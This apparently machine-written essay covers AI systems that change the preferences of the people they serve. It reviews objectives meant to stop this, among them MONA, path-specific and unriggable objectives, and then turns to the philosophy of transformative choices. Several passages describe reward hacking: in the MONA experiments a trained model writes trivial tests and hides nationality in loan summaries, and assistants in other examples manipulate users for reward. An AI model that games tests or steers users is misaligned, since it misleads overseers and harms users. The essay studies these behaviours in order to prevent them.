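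In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that idealization can settle what a person should value. He argues that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often in the present. Different ways of idealizing a person produce different idealized selves, and the person can't use one of these selves to choose among them without already trusting it. The person can still consult them as advisers, but has to decide how much authority to give each one.

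If Carlsmith is right, an AI that serves idealized preferences still depends on a decision by the actual person, whom it can influence. An assistant could ask Alice before each small step whether she endorses it, but ten steps she endorses could still take her from health-minded to carefree. Yudkowsky's notion of distance helps here because he would keep track of the total change.

### Acting only where extrapolations agree

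An AI could also act only on the preferences that the different ideals share. The Alice who settled on salad and the Alice who settled on burgers would both want to know her true blood pressure and to avoid spoiled food. The assistant can act on those wishes and leave the choice of dinner to her.

Carroll and colleagues' "unambiguous desirability" is a formal version of this rule. It requires a policy to be no worse than doing nothing under every reward function. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the AI picks one that it can't improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. A developer can include the reward function of an ideal state of mind, even if the person will never reach that state. The AI must then avoid policies that are worse than doing nothing under the ideal reward function, but it doesn't optimize for that function alone. A mistaken ideal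 can therefore make the AI too cautious, but it can't by itself make the AI do something that is worse than doing nothing under the person's other reward functions.

Requiring agreement may leave the AI able to do very little. In Bob's case, natural Bob and believer Bob disagree about every evening, so the only acceptable option is to do nothing. In the forum discussion *CEV*, one commenter argues that agreement becomes harder the further people are extrapolated, because they differ more in what they aspire to than in how they live. Another suggests finding what people agree on first and extrapolating only that. This would make agreement easier, but it starts from people's present views, which AI may already have changed. Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to bring people closer together, though no one can run it to check. He thinks more knowledge would remove disagreements that come from mistakes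 about facts. He also thinks that hatreds cancel out, because enemies hate each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

Agreement does not always show that an action is harmless. Carroll and colleagues find that their rule favours making the man who drinks too little water anxious about dehydration, since even his anxious self would rather drink two units than one. They say it is hard to judge whether this is acceptable. An AI that acts on agreement could also gain more freedom to act by making people's preferences more alike, since they would then agree more.

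### When serving the ideal changes the person

An AI can still change people even if it knows their ideal preferences perfectly and no one can tamper with those ideals. Suppose Alice would want to nurse her sick father at home if she were fully informed. Her ideal reward function gives 5 to each month of nursing and 1 to each month he spends in a care home. The assistant can persuade her to take him in. After two months she is exhausted and no longer cares about having him at home, and she would now give each further month −3. Her ideal reward function still gives a year of nursing a total reward of 60 and a year in the care home 12, so the assistant keeps encouraging her, just as Derek's assistant kept him writing poetry.

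A defender of idealization can say that this was the wrong ideal, since a fully informed Alice would have foreseen the exhaustion and given those months a lower score. If she had scored them below 1, the assistant would have stopped encouraging her after two months. Carroll and colleagues accept that a privileged reward is fine if it leads to good behaviour, but say the difficulty is finding one.

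But a fully informed Alice might foresee the exhaustion and still want to go ahead, as people sometimes do when they think a duty is worth the harm to themselves. The assistant would then correctly follow her idealized preferences while acting against her actual wishes for ten months. CEV is meant to account for predictable regret, but whether that protects Alice depends on whether her exhausted self has learned something about nursing that the idealization should include, or is only too tired to judge.

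## Training objectives designed to remove the incentive to influence

The assistants that served Derek's ambition and Alice's ideal of nursing her father had fixed targets but still changed Derek and Alice. A developer can also keep the target and change the training so that the system gains nothing by changing people. Each available design removes only some of the incentives to influence people.

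### Shorter horizons

The simplest change is to count reward over fewer future steps. With a horizon of one evening, Alice's assistant earns 1 point for ordering salad and 0 for soothing her, so it orders salad. With a horizon of just two evenings, it earns 3 points for soothing her and 2 for ordering salads, so it has an incentive to change her.

Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of horizon length. During training, a system can't carry out influence that takes more steps than its horizon covers, so a short horizon rules out slow persuasion. A short horizon also leaves less time to make up for any reward lost while changing someone. But it leaves out harm that appears after the horizon ends, which can make influence look better than it is.

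Their Theorem 1 concerns the reward a system gives up to change someone, under real-time evaluation. It covers a predictable world in which a person has two possible states of mind and only a particular action moves the person from the first to the second, permanently. If the system can get more reward per step in the long run after the change than it could without it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change, because the initial loss is fixed while the gain accumulates. For example, if soothing makes Alice carefree for good, the assistant gets 3 points an evening instead of 1, so it would recover even an initial loss of 100 points in 50 evenings. With an advantage of 0.1 points an evening, recovery would take 1,000 evenings. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be.

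The shortest horizon isn't safe either, as the clickbait example showed. Suppose a reader who trusts a news feed values a day of clickbait at 3 and a day of real news at 2. One day of clickbait destroys the trust, and from then on the reader values a day of either at 1. Clickbait earns more over one day, but over ten days showing only news earns 20, while showing only clickbait earns 12. The best ten-day plan earns 21 by switching to clickbait on the last day, when the loss of trust no longer affects the total. A system that makes a new plan each day, always looking at least two days ahead, keeps showing news because the current day is never the last in its plan.

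YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn to make viewing addictive, which takes more time. Testing a short horizon and a long one also doesn't show whether the horizons in between create an incentive to influence. In one constructed example, the system must stick to its first choice. Doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influencing the person loses 10 on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested 5 and 20 would find no incentive at either.

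A short horizon also makes a system less useful, since it can't plan for benefits that come later. And developers can accidentally bring the long horizon back if they train on predictions of long-term satisfaction, as in the retraining example with Alice.

### Foresight supplied by an overseer

A system that looks one step ahead can still act with foresight if somebody else provides it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

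$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T, \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

The overseer can be a person or another model, but must give the approval score without seeing the outcome. If Alice's assistant soothes her on the first evening, the 27 points from later evenings don't count towards that decision. The assistant is rewarded for soothing her only if the overseer expects good to come of it.

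Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two tasks, each with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned reward by passing those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then poor code that passed them. Similarly, Alice's assistant makes her easier to please before it tries to please her. MONA kept the rewards for each step the same but stopped counting the program's reward towards the test-writing step. The model then scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

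In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same teacher's finances favourably if she was Welsh and doubtfully if she was English. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and its decisions no longer depended on nationality.

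MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a separate, frozen model decided after reading the summary, the hidden signals returned. They therefore prefer approval based on foresight to hindsight simulation, the method used for the shopping assistants, because hindsight can reward a system for steering what happens before the rating. Foresight removes that reward, but the system can still gain approval by persuading the overseer to expect a good result. The researchers accept that this incentive remains and that MONA does not address sycophancy, which takes only one step.

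A system trained with MONA learns only plans that its overseer can recognize as good, which is the method's main drawback. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty producing it. In January 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of the time, because the dangers it guards against were still limited. Their experiments, which had no human users, show that cutting the link between steps removes an incentive to rig later scores. Those scores came from a set of tests or a model, never from a person whose preferences had changed.

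### Preferences the person would have had without the AI

Other designs keep the long horizon but change which preferences they use to evaluate outcomes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed scoring recommendations partly by the preferences users would have had without the recommender.

A developer then has to predict how preferences would change under a system that nobody has used yet. The researchers train a network on records of what earlier users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history so far, and training adjusts the network when those preferences would have made the user's next choice unlikely. To test a new recommender, the developer has it pick items for simulated users while the network predicts their choices and later preferences. The method requires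 assuming a rule that links preferences to choices, and the researchers use a version of the Boltzmann model.

Ideally, the comparison would be with a user who could survey all the available content unaided. As a practical substitute, the researchers use the preferences a user would develop from random recommendations, $u^{\text{rnd}}_t$. Their training objective values each item the user picks in three ways and adds the results:

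$$r(u_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u^{\text{rnd}}_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the user's preferences at the time, $u_0$ the initial preferences, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights, both set to 1 in the tests.

The simulated users chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting them toward those preferences. The table shows the average total value of the recommendations by each standard.

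| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, combined objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, combined objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender drove users towards a single set of preferences, and its recommendations had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The combined objective largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

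The researchers calculated these figures using the true rules by which the simulated users changed. When they evaluated the long-horizon systems with the learned network instead, the combined objective still scored higher than the ordinary one. But the network overestimated the ordinary long-horizon recommender, the system it was most important to flag, giving it a total of 8.91 on the three standards when the true total was 6.33. Real users change in more complicated ways, and nobody can look up their true preferences to check the network's estimates.

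In their later formal model, Carroll and colleagues examine an objective that uses these natural preferences alone. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. An AI with this objective would leave Bob alone. The objective also avoids one fault of initial evaluation, because if a therapy client was going to question his habits anyway, it would take his new views into account. But it gives the AI no credit for helping him reach views he would never have reached without it.

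The objective also fails in two familiar cases. Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing, so the assistant scores well by pushing him into a life he dislikes. A reader who had never seen clickbait would still trust the feed and value each day of clickbait at 3. The objective therefore scores ten days of clickbait at 30 and ten days of news at 20, although the actual reader stops trusting the feed after the first day of clickbait.

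### Ignoring effects that pass through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) diagrams the routes by which an action earns reward and excludes those that run through the person's preferences. For Alice, the diagram has four boxes: the assistant's action, the meals she eats, her preferences and the reward. Arrows run from the action to the meals and her preferences, and from both of those to the reward. Another runs from the meals to her later preferences, since eating burgers may change her tastes.

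Farquhar and colleagues call preferences delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify which ones would be best, and deliberately steering them can easily do harm. They delete the arrows in the diagram that carry the effects of the assistant's action to Alice's preferences. They then set her preferences to what they would have been if the assistant had taken some default action. Soothing her no longer raises the score, because Alice is health-minded in the altered diagram whatever the assistant says.

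In their own example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one. Likewise, Alice's assistant would start ordering burgers if she became carefree on her own, so this design can avoid the lock-in that comes from fixing her preferences at the start.

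To train such a system, a developer must work out what would have happened if an action had changed Alice's meals but left her preferences alone. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure this, because eating the meals affects her preferences. The developer has to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions. The developer must also choose a source for the default, such as a trusted policy, a rule for how preferences usually develop, or Alice's current preferences held constant.

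A system trained without an incentive to influence people's preferences can still change them. In a simulated news service, readers became more interested in whatever topics they saw. All three choices of default slowed the drift in readers' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept returning to the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where preferences are stable, meaning that unplanned influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are influenced from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since the shift in attitudes there may have been unplanned.

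### Learning processes that the system cannot rig

A system that is still learning what someone wants can also influence the answers it learns from, which Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter call feedback tampering. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that guard against this. It uses the example of a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. Banking earns 10 points as a goal and medicine earns 1, because banking is easier to succeed in.

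| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal chance | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each gives either answer with equal chance, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

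A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner's actions can reveal but not change. It is unriggable if the learner can't shift the result on average. Formally, if $R$ is the reward function the learner ends up with, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid \text{history so far}]$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. In the middle row, the child can't raise the chance of "banker" above half. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.

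A riggable process can lead a learner to act against every goal it might adopt. Suppose that in the last row the child loses 1 point by asking the mother and nothing by asking the father. If the goal is banking, asking the father scores 10 and asking the mother scores 9. If the goal is medicine, the scores are 1 and 0. Yet the child asks the mother, because she will say banker, for a final score of 9, while the father will say doctor, for a final score of 1.

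Armstrong and colleagues use a chess program to show that an unriggable process can still give an AI an incentive to influence its goal. A coin toss decides which colour the program plays, and it is supposed to earn reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it earns reward if its own colour fails to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process counts as unriggable. But the program does best to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

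Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reverse holds on average if the set of possible worlds is large enough. They describe riggability as similar to Everitt and Hutter's incentive to tamper with feedback. Two of the remedies that Everitt and Hutter analyse, uninfluenceable and counterfactual reward modelling, meet the stronger definition, uninfluenceability.

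If Alice's assistant learns her tastes from her orders, it can rig the learning process by soothing her. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Armstrong's group proposed learning from what would have happened if the system had not acted. The assistant would then aim for whatever Alice would have ordered if it had stayed silent. Soothing her would not change that target, but the target would also leave out any love of cooking she gained from the assistant's teaching.

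### Forbidding influence or requiring unanimity

A developer could instead forbid influence outright. One objective that Carroll and colleagues compare maximizes satisfaction at each moment, but allows only policies that leave every sequence of cognitive states exactly as likely as it would be without the AI. Under this objective, the AI leaves Bob and Derek alone and shows the reader real news. But cognitive states include beliefs and moods, so telling Alice that it will rain could break the rule. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only acceptable policy.

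Unambiguous desirability, the unanimity rule behind their objective ParetoUD, is more permissive, because it allows any policy that no version of the person rates below doing nothing. Diana's trainer shows how little this may allow. With the scores from that example, the two Dianas' totals over a week are:

| Days with a nudge | Tired Diana's total | Energetic Diana's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | −700 |
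| 1 | −40 | −500 |
| 7 | −700 | 700 |

Each nudge takes 110 points from tired Diana's total and adds 200 to energetic Diana's. Tired Diana therefore vetoes even one nudge, or a 1% chance of one. Any version of a person who rates doing nothing above every alternative can block them all in the same way. Energetic Diana's larger gain can't outweigh the veto, because the rule never compares one version's points with another's. Avoiding that comparison is also the rule's main attraction, because it removes the need for a common scale across a person's states of mind.

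The rule can allow the AI to act when every version of the person dislikes the status quo. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can encourage either career. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the rule permits either kind of encouragement. But the cook and the teacher each prefer their own career, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. If the system picks one at random, it still determines what Taylor will care about.

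The rule also becomes stricter as the AI becomes more persuasive. If an assistant became able to turn Alice into someone who rejected all help from AI, that version of her would have a veto and the assistant could do nothing, even if that version never existed and Alice wanted the help. A developer could exclude such far-fetched versions, but would then be deciding which of Alice's possible selves have a veto.

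### Defining a world without the AI

Natural-preference scoring, the ban on influence and the unanimity rule all require a developer to specify a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the AI. Path-specific objectives need some default in place of this baseline, while short horizons and MONA don't require the baseline. The substitutes researchers use for it have effects of their own. In the simulated recommender experiment, Carroll and colleagues found that random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, towards the region opposite the one the trained recommenders favoured. In the X experiment, the chronological feed still included accounts that the algorithm had led people to follow, so it didn't show what they would have read without the algorithm.

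Once most people use an assistant every day, a world without it becomes even harder to define, because an Alice who had never used one might still take advice from friends and doctors who do.

The result of the unanimity rule can also depend on whether the assistant is compared with one that falls silent or one that never existed. Suppose that before Alice had an assistant, every version of her would have rated an ordinary evening at 0. After a year of relying on it, she has forgotten how to plan a meal, and every version would rate an evening without it at −5. The assistant now provides evenings that they all rate at −2. It passes the rule when compared with falling silent tonight, but fails when compared with never having existed. Under the first comparison, a system could therefore make the rule easier to pass by making people dependent on it.

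A developer could preserve some evidence of how preferences develop without the full assistant by giving a randomly chosen group a very limited version from launch day and tracking their preferences. But those people would still live among users of the full version. The results would also describe the group, while most of these objectives require an estimate of what one particular person would have come to want.

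## Transformative choices and changing selves

People have trouble predicting what they would come to want, even when no AI is involved. Someone who has a child, emigrates or joins a religious order may come to care about different things, and she may then judge the choice differently than she would have before. Philosophers have asked how anyone can make such a choice rationally. Their cases involve the same conflict between old and new preferences as Alice's, except that the person usually decides for herself whether to change.

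### Becoming a vampire

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book on transformative choices, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a person who gets a one-time offer to become a vampire. Modern vampires drink only the blood of farm animals, so no human gets hurt. The person's friends have all accepted and love their new lives, but they say a human can't understand what it is like. The person would naturally decide by comparing life as a human with life as a vampire, but only vampires know what the second is like. She also has reason to distrust her friends' enthusiasm, since they now have vampires' preferences.

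Part of her difficulty is that she lacks knowledge. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people learn something from it that they could not learn without having it. Paul's everyday example is a traveller in Thailand choosing between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, a fruit she has never tasted. People have compared eating durian to eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer, and chefs disagree about whether it is delicious or disgusting. The traveller cannot learn from these descriptions what durian will taste like to her.

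That matters because, in standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The traveller might value pineapple at 5, but according to Paul she cannot assign a value to durian, so she cannot do the calculation. She can toss a coin to choose her breakfast, but that is a poor way to make a major decision, such as whether to become a vampire.

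The choice is also difficult because the bite would change what she cares about. Paul calls such an experience personally transformative. Tasting durian is not, since the traveller's goals in life stay the same. Soothing Alice changes what she cares about but teaches her little, because she already knows both salads and burgers. Becoming a vampire would both teach a person a lot and change what she cares about, and Paul thinks some real choices do too, such as having a first child. Another of her examples is a man born deaf who has built his life around the Deaf community and is considering an implant that would let him hear. He doesn't know what hearing is like, and he may value his present life differently once he does.

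Researchers can rarely produce transformative experiences on demand, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites laboratory studies of psychedelic drugs that recorded both kinds of change.

### Big decisions

Before Paul's book, Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that decision theory has a limited range. She suggests that it works only for middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. In a small decision, such as choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes, a shopper has nothing to deliberate about and just picks one (Oxford University Press, 2021). In a middle-sized decision, people weigh the options by what they want. A big decision is irreversible and changes the wants people would use to weigh the options.

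She concludes that people can't make big decisions rationally, in the sense of finding the best option, but can still make them reasonably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, deciding reasonably means making the change less abrupt and keeping a way back. For example, a couple might live together before deciding whether to marry.

A trial of this kind gives the couple some of the knowledge they lacked, because they find out what living together is like. It helps less with the problem of changing preferences, because the trial itself may change their preferences. After two years, they may both want to marry partly because living together has given them that desire.

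### Testimony, uncertainty and discovery

Many of Paul's critics think she underrates what people can learn from others. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone who has looked inside is glad to have looked into, though none of them can describe the experience. It seems rational to look, so a person can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Other critics say people are seldom completely ignorant of what a transformative experience will be like. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience.

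Some evidence also suggests that these choices are less special than Paul thinks. Villiger's survey *Transformative Experience* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This doesn't show that they predict either well.

Other people's testimony helps a person predict her own experience only to the extent that she resembles them. Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who can't rule out declining one doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. Paul adds that a person who relies on other people's ratings isn't choosing authentically, because she isn't choosing by what the life would be like for her. That standard seems high, since patients accept a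 surgeon's word about how painful an operation will be, and few people would call their consent inauthentic.

Good testimony therefore supplies much of the missing knowledge, but it doesn't deal with the change in preferences. If the vampires are entirely truthful, the person learns that she would love being a vampire by a vampire's standards, but not whether a human should care about those standards. The mystery box avoids this problem because, as far as anyone has said, looking inside doesn't change people's tastes.

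A second reply treats an unknown value like any other unknown. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) defends a version of it. If half of the people who resemble the traveller value durian at 10 and half at −4, its expected value to her is 3, and she should order the pineapple. The same method can forecast changes of preference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified example, if 95% of new parents wished they were childless again, a person considering having a child should expect a 95% chance of coming to wish the same.

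This reply fills the gap in the calculation if the reports come from similar people who use similar scales. Some of Paul's critics think the gap often doesn't matter, because people also care about money, duty and their partner's wishes, and these may be enough to settle the choice. They say only "texture fetishists" care mainly about how a life feels from the inside. Villiger defends Paul by arguing that the unknown feeling could always be good or bad enough to outweigh everything the person knows. The dispute seems to depend on whether there is a limit to how much the feeling can matter to that person.

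Even if a person could predict her later preferences perfectly, she would still not know how much they should count. According to Villiger, Yoaav Isaacs argues that they shouldn't count at all, because standard decision theory uses only the preferences a person has when she decides. A human who finds the idea of drinking blood repulsive should therefore refuse to become a vampire, even if she is certain she would love it afterwards. This rule is definite, and it gives her present self complete control over how her later selves live.

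Paul herself proposes that the person ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become, regardless of how well it turns out. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this. If an unknown feeling can outweigh every other consideration, it can outweigh curiosity too. It is also hard to choose between two transformative options, such as becoming a vampire and becoming a werewolf, on the basis of curiosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that choosing parenthood on this basis leaves out concern for the child.

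Someone who chooses an experience in order to discover what it is like doesn't need to know that beforehand. But when the experience also changes the person's preferences, this proposal bases the choice on the present self's curiosity, even though the later self, who may not be curious at all, bears the consequences.

### The Russian nobleman

Even if a person knew exactly how each of her possible selves would feel, she would still have to decide whose preferences count. Derek Parfit examines this problem on its own in *Reasons and Persons*, which also inspired the example of the unhappy poet.

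A young Russian socialist will one day inherit large estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also tells her to regard him as no longer existing if he ever gives up his ideals.

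If the middle-aged man asks for his land back, his wife is in the same position as Alice's assistant, which Alice told to refuse her later requests for fast food. The wife could take her husband's remark literally and treat the older man as a different person, who would have no standing to release her from her promise. But by the same reasoning, the young man would have given away somebody else's land. If she regards them as the same man, she has to choose between his old instruction and his new one, and the fact that the old one came first doesn't show that it is better.

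The same difficulty arises for people with dementia who wrote instructions about their medical care years earlier and now seem to want something else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, if the illness has made someone a different person, following the old instructions binds one person to another's wishes.

More information wouldn't have reconciled the Russian with his older self. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) explains why by distinguishing ideals from wishes that are conditional on our still having them later. A bachelor may want to marry only if he would still want to be married afterwards, so he will drop the idea if he learns that he wouldn't. But Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has by then become dishonest and lazy. The Russian's socialism is an ideal of this kind, and he signs because he predicts that he will lose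 it. This is a problem for methods that idealize preferences by adding information, because two fully informed versions of the same man could still disagree.

### Judging a life by the person who leads it

In Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), a person considering marriage will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single.

Bykvist's answer is to ignore how people would feel about lives they don't lead. A life should count by how the person feels about it while living it. His later paper shows what this means with a grid of numbers, where positive numbers stand for favouring a life and negative numbers for disfavouring it. In one of its cases, a person has two possible lives:

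| | Rating of life 1 | Rating of life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If the person leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If the person leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist concludes that life 2 is better for this person by comparing the rating they would give each life while leading it. They would rate life 1 at 0, meaning they would be indifferent to it, and life 2 at 6, meaning they would be glad of it. The opposite conclusion also seems natural, because whichever life they lead, they will rate life 1 two points higher than life 2.

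He also argues against going by which life people prefer, because that rule can produce a cycle. Suppose that, of three possible lives, anyone leading the first or second prefers the first to the second, anyone leading the second or third prefers the second to the third, and anyone leading the first or third prefers the third to the first. The cycle arises even though each version of the person ranks the lives consistently. Comparing the numbers on the diagonal can't produce a cycle, because each life gets just one number.

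However, like real-time evaluation, the diagonal rule needs a common scale for different selves. It also seems to favour soothing Alice, because ten burger evenings are worth 30 to the carefree woman she would become, while ten salad evenings are worth only 10 to the health-minded woman she would otherwise remain. Health-minded Alice's horror at becoming carefree doesn't count under the rule, because that self wouldn't be living the carefree life.

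Bykvist could resist this conclusion in two ways. His model assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, so it doesn't cover an Alice who changes partway through. He also assumes that all preferences in the model are rational, autonomous and authentic. If the soothing made Alice's new preferences less than autonomous, they would be excluded before any comparison. But then the test for autonomy would protect Alice without the diagonal rule.

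### Weighing past, present and future selves

In Pettigrew's view, whoever makes a decision makes it on behalf of all the selves that make up one person, so each self should have a say. He spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that as a parent he might come to value time with the child above time with his friends. LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves* includes his comparison of the decision-maker to the head of a university department, a job that rotates among its members. The head may give some extra weight to her own projects but must also consider everyone else's.

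To score an outcome, Pettigrew takes the value that each self in that future places on it, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results:

$$V(o) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(o), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Here $u_i(o)$ is the value that self $i$ places on outcome $o$, and $w_i$ is that self's weight.

Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to emigrate, which would change what she values. She now values emigrating at 10 and staying at 0. If she goes, her changed later self will value having gone at −5. If she stays, her unchanged later self will value having stayed at 4. Let $w$ be the weight of present Nadia, with the rest going to whichever later Nadia exists. To keep things simple, her past selves get no weight. Then

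$$V(\text{emigrate}) = 10w - 5(1-w) = 15w - 5, \qquad V(\text{stay}) = 4(1-w) = 4 - 4w.$$

Emigrating wins only if $19w > 9$, so present Nadia must have more than 9/19 of the weight, or about 47%.

| Present Nadia's weight | Emigrate | Stay | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.25 | 3 | Stay |
| 40% | 1 | 2.4 | Stay |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2 | Emigrate |
| 75% | 6.25 | 1 | Emigrate |

Everyone who uses this table agrees about what each Nadia wants, but they can still disagree about what she should do, because that depends on the weights.

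Pettigrew limits the weights a person may choose. She must normally give every self some weight, though she may ignore one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to the future selves whom the decision affects most. Within these limits, she may favour her present self or treat all her selves equally. For Nadia, weights of 40% and 50% both seem permissible, but they lead to opposite answers.

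Combining the preferences of Nadia's possible selves also differs from combining those of a department's members, because her choice determines which selves will exist and therefore whose preferences count. The Nadia who regrets emigrating will exist only if she emigrates, and the contented one only if she stays.

This has an awkward consequence, because Pettigrew also lets people give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them. Suppose Nadia gives her later self 60% of the weight if she stays and is unchanged, but only 20% if she emigrates and changes. Emigrating then scores 7 and staying 2.4. If she gave her later self 60% in both cases, staying would win. So the more a choice would change her, the less weight she may give her later objection. A person may be entitled to treat her own future that way, but it would be dangerous to let anyone else who wanted to change her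 use the same rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two objections Paul has made to Pettigrew's account. One is that it treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty was how to see them as oneself. The other is that it assumes the selves' values can be measured on one scale. If changed Nadia's regret belonged at −10 on present Nadia's scale instead of −5, giving the selves equal weight would favour staying, by 2 to 0. Pettigrew proposes ways of matching the scales, but whether any of them works is still in dispute.

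### When an intervention changes its judge

Governments sometimes influence people's choices through nudges, which change how options appear without removing any of them. For example, a library café might list healthy dishes first because people tend to pick what they see first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), Pettigrew takes this to mean that they would be glad of the nudge afterwards if they had all the evidence, enough time to reflect and no biases.

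Paul and Sunstein objected in 2019 that this test often goes wrong when a nudge leads to a transformative experience. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers to stay childless into adopting a child. He bonds with the child and becomes glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test because it produced the preferences he now judges it by. Turning Bob into a believer was acceptable under final evaluation for the same reason.

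Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, distinguished cases like this from those in which people have clear preferences beforehand or only need help with self-control. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, call the "as judged by themselves" test indeterminate for transformative experiences, since people might be happy whichever option they chose. They think some measure of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the alternatives are comparable.

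Expecting to be glad of a choice afterwards can be a poor reason to make it, even when the gladness would be sincere and well informed. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and will not wish for a different one, but she should obviously still wait.

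One remedy is to ask people both before and after the nudge. This protects the man who wanted to stay childless, but it doesn't protect a second would-be parent Pettigrew describes. The table gives Pettigrew's numbers for both people.

| | Values before: childless / parent | Values after adopting: childless / parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 / 8 | 4 / 128 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 / 128 | 8 / 12 |

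The unhappy parent prefers adopting both before and after he does it, so a nudge towards adopting passes both tests. But adopting takes him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. The tests don't measure this loss because they depend only on which life he ranks higher at each time.

Pettigrew therefore applies the before-and-after test to weighted values. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, adoption scores 99 for the unhappy parent and staying childless scores 120, so the nudge fails the test. For the happy parent, adoption scores 38 and staying childless scores 12, so the nudge passes before the adoption. It also passes afterwards if he then gives his new self more weight than his old one.

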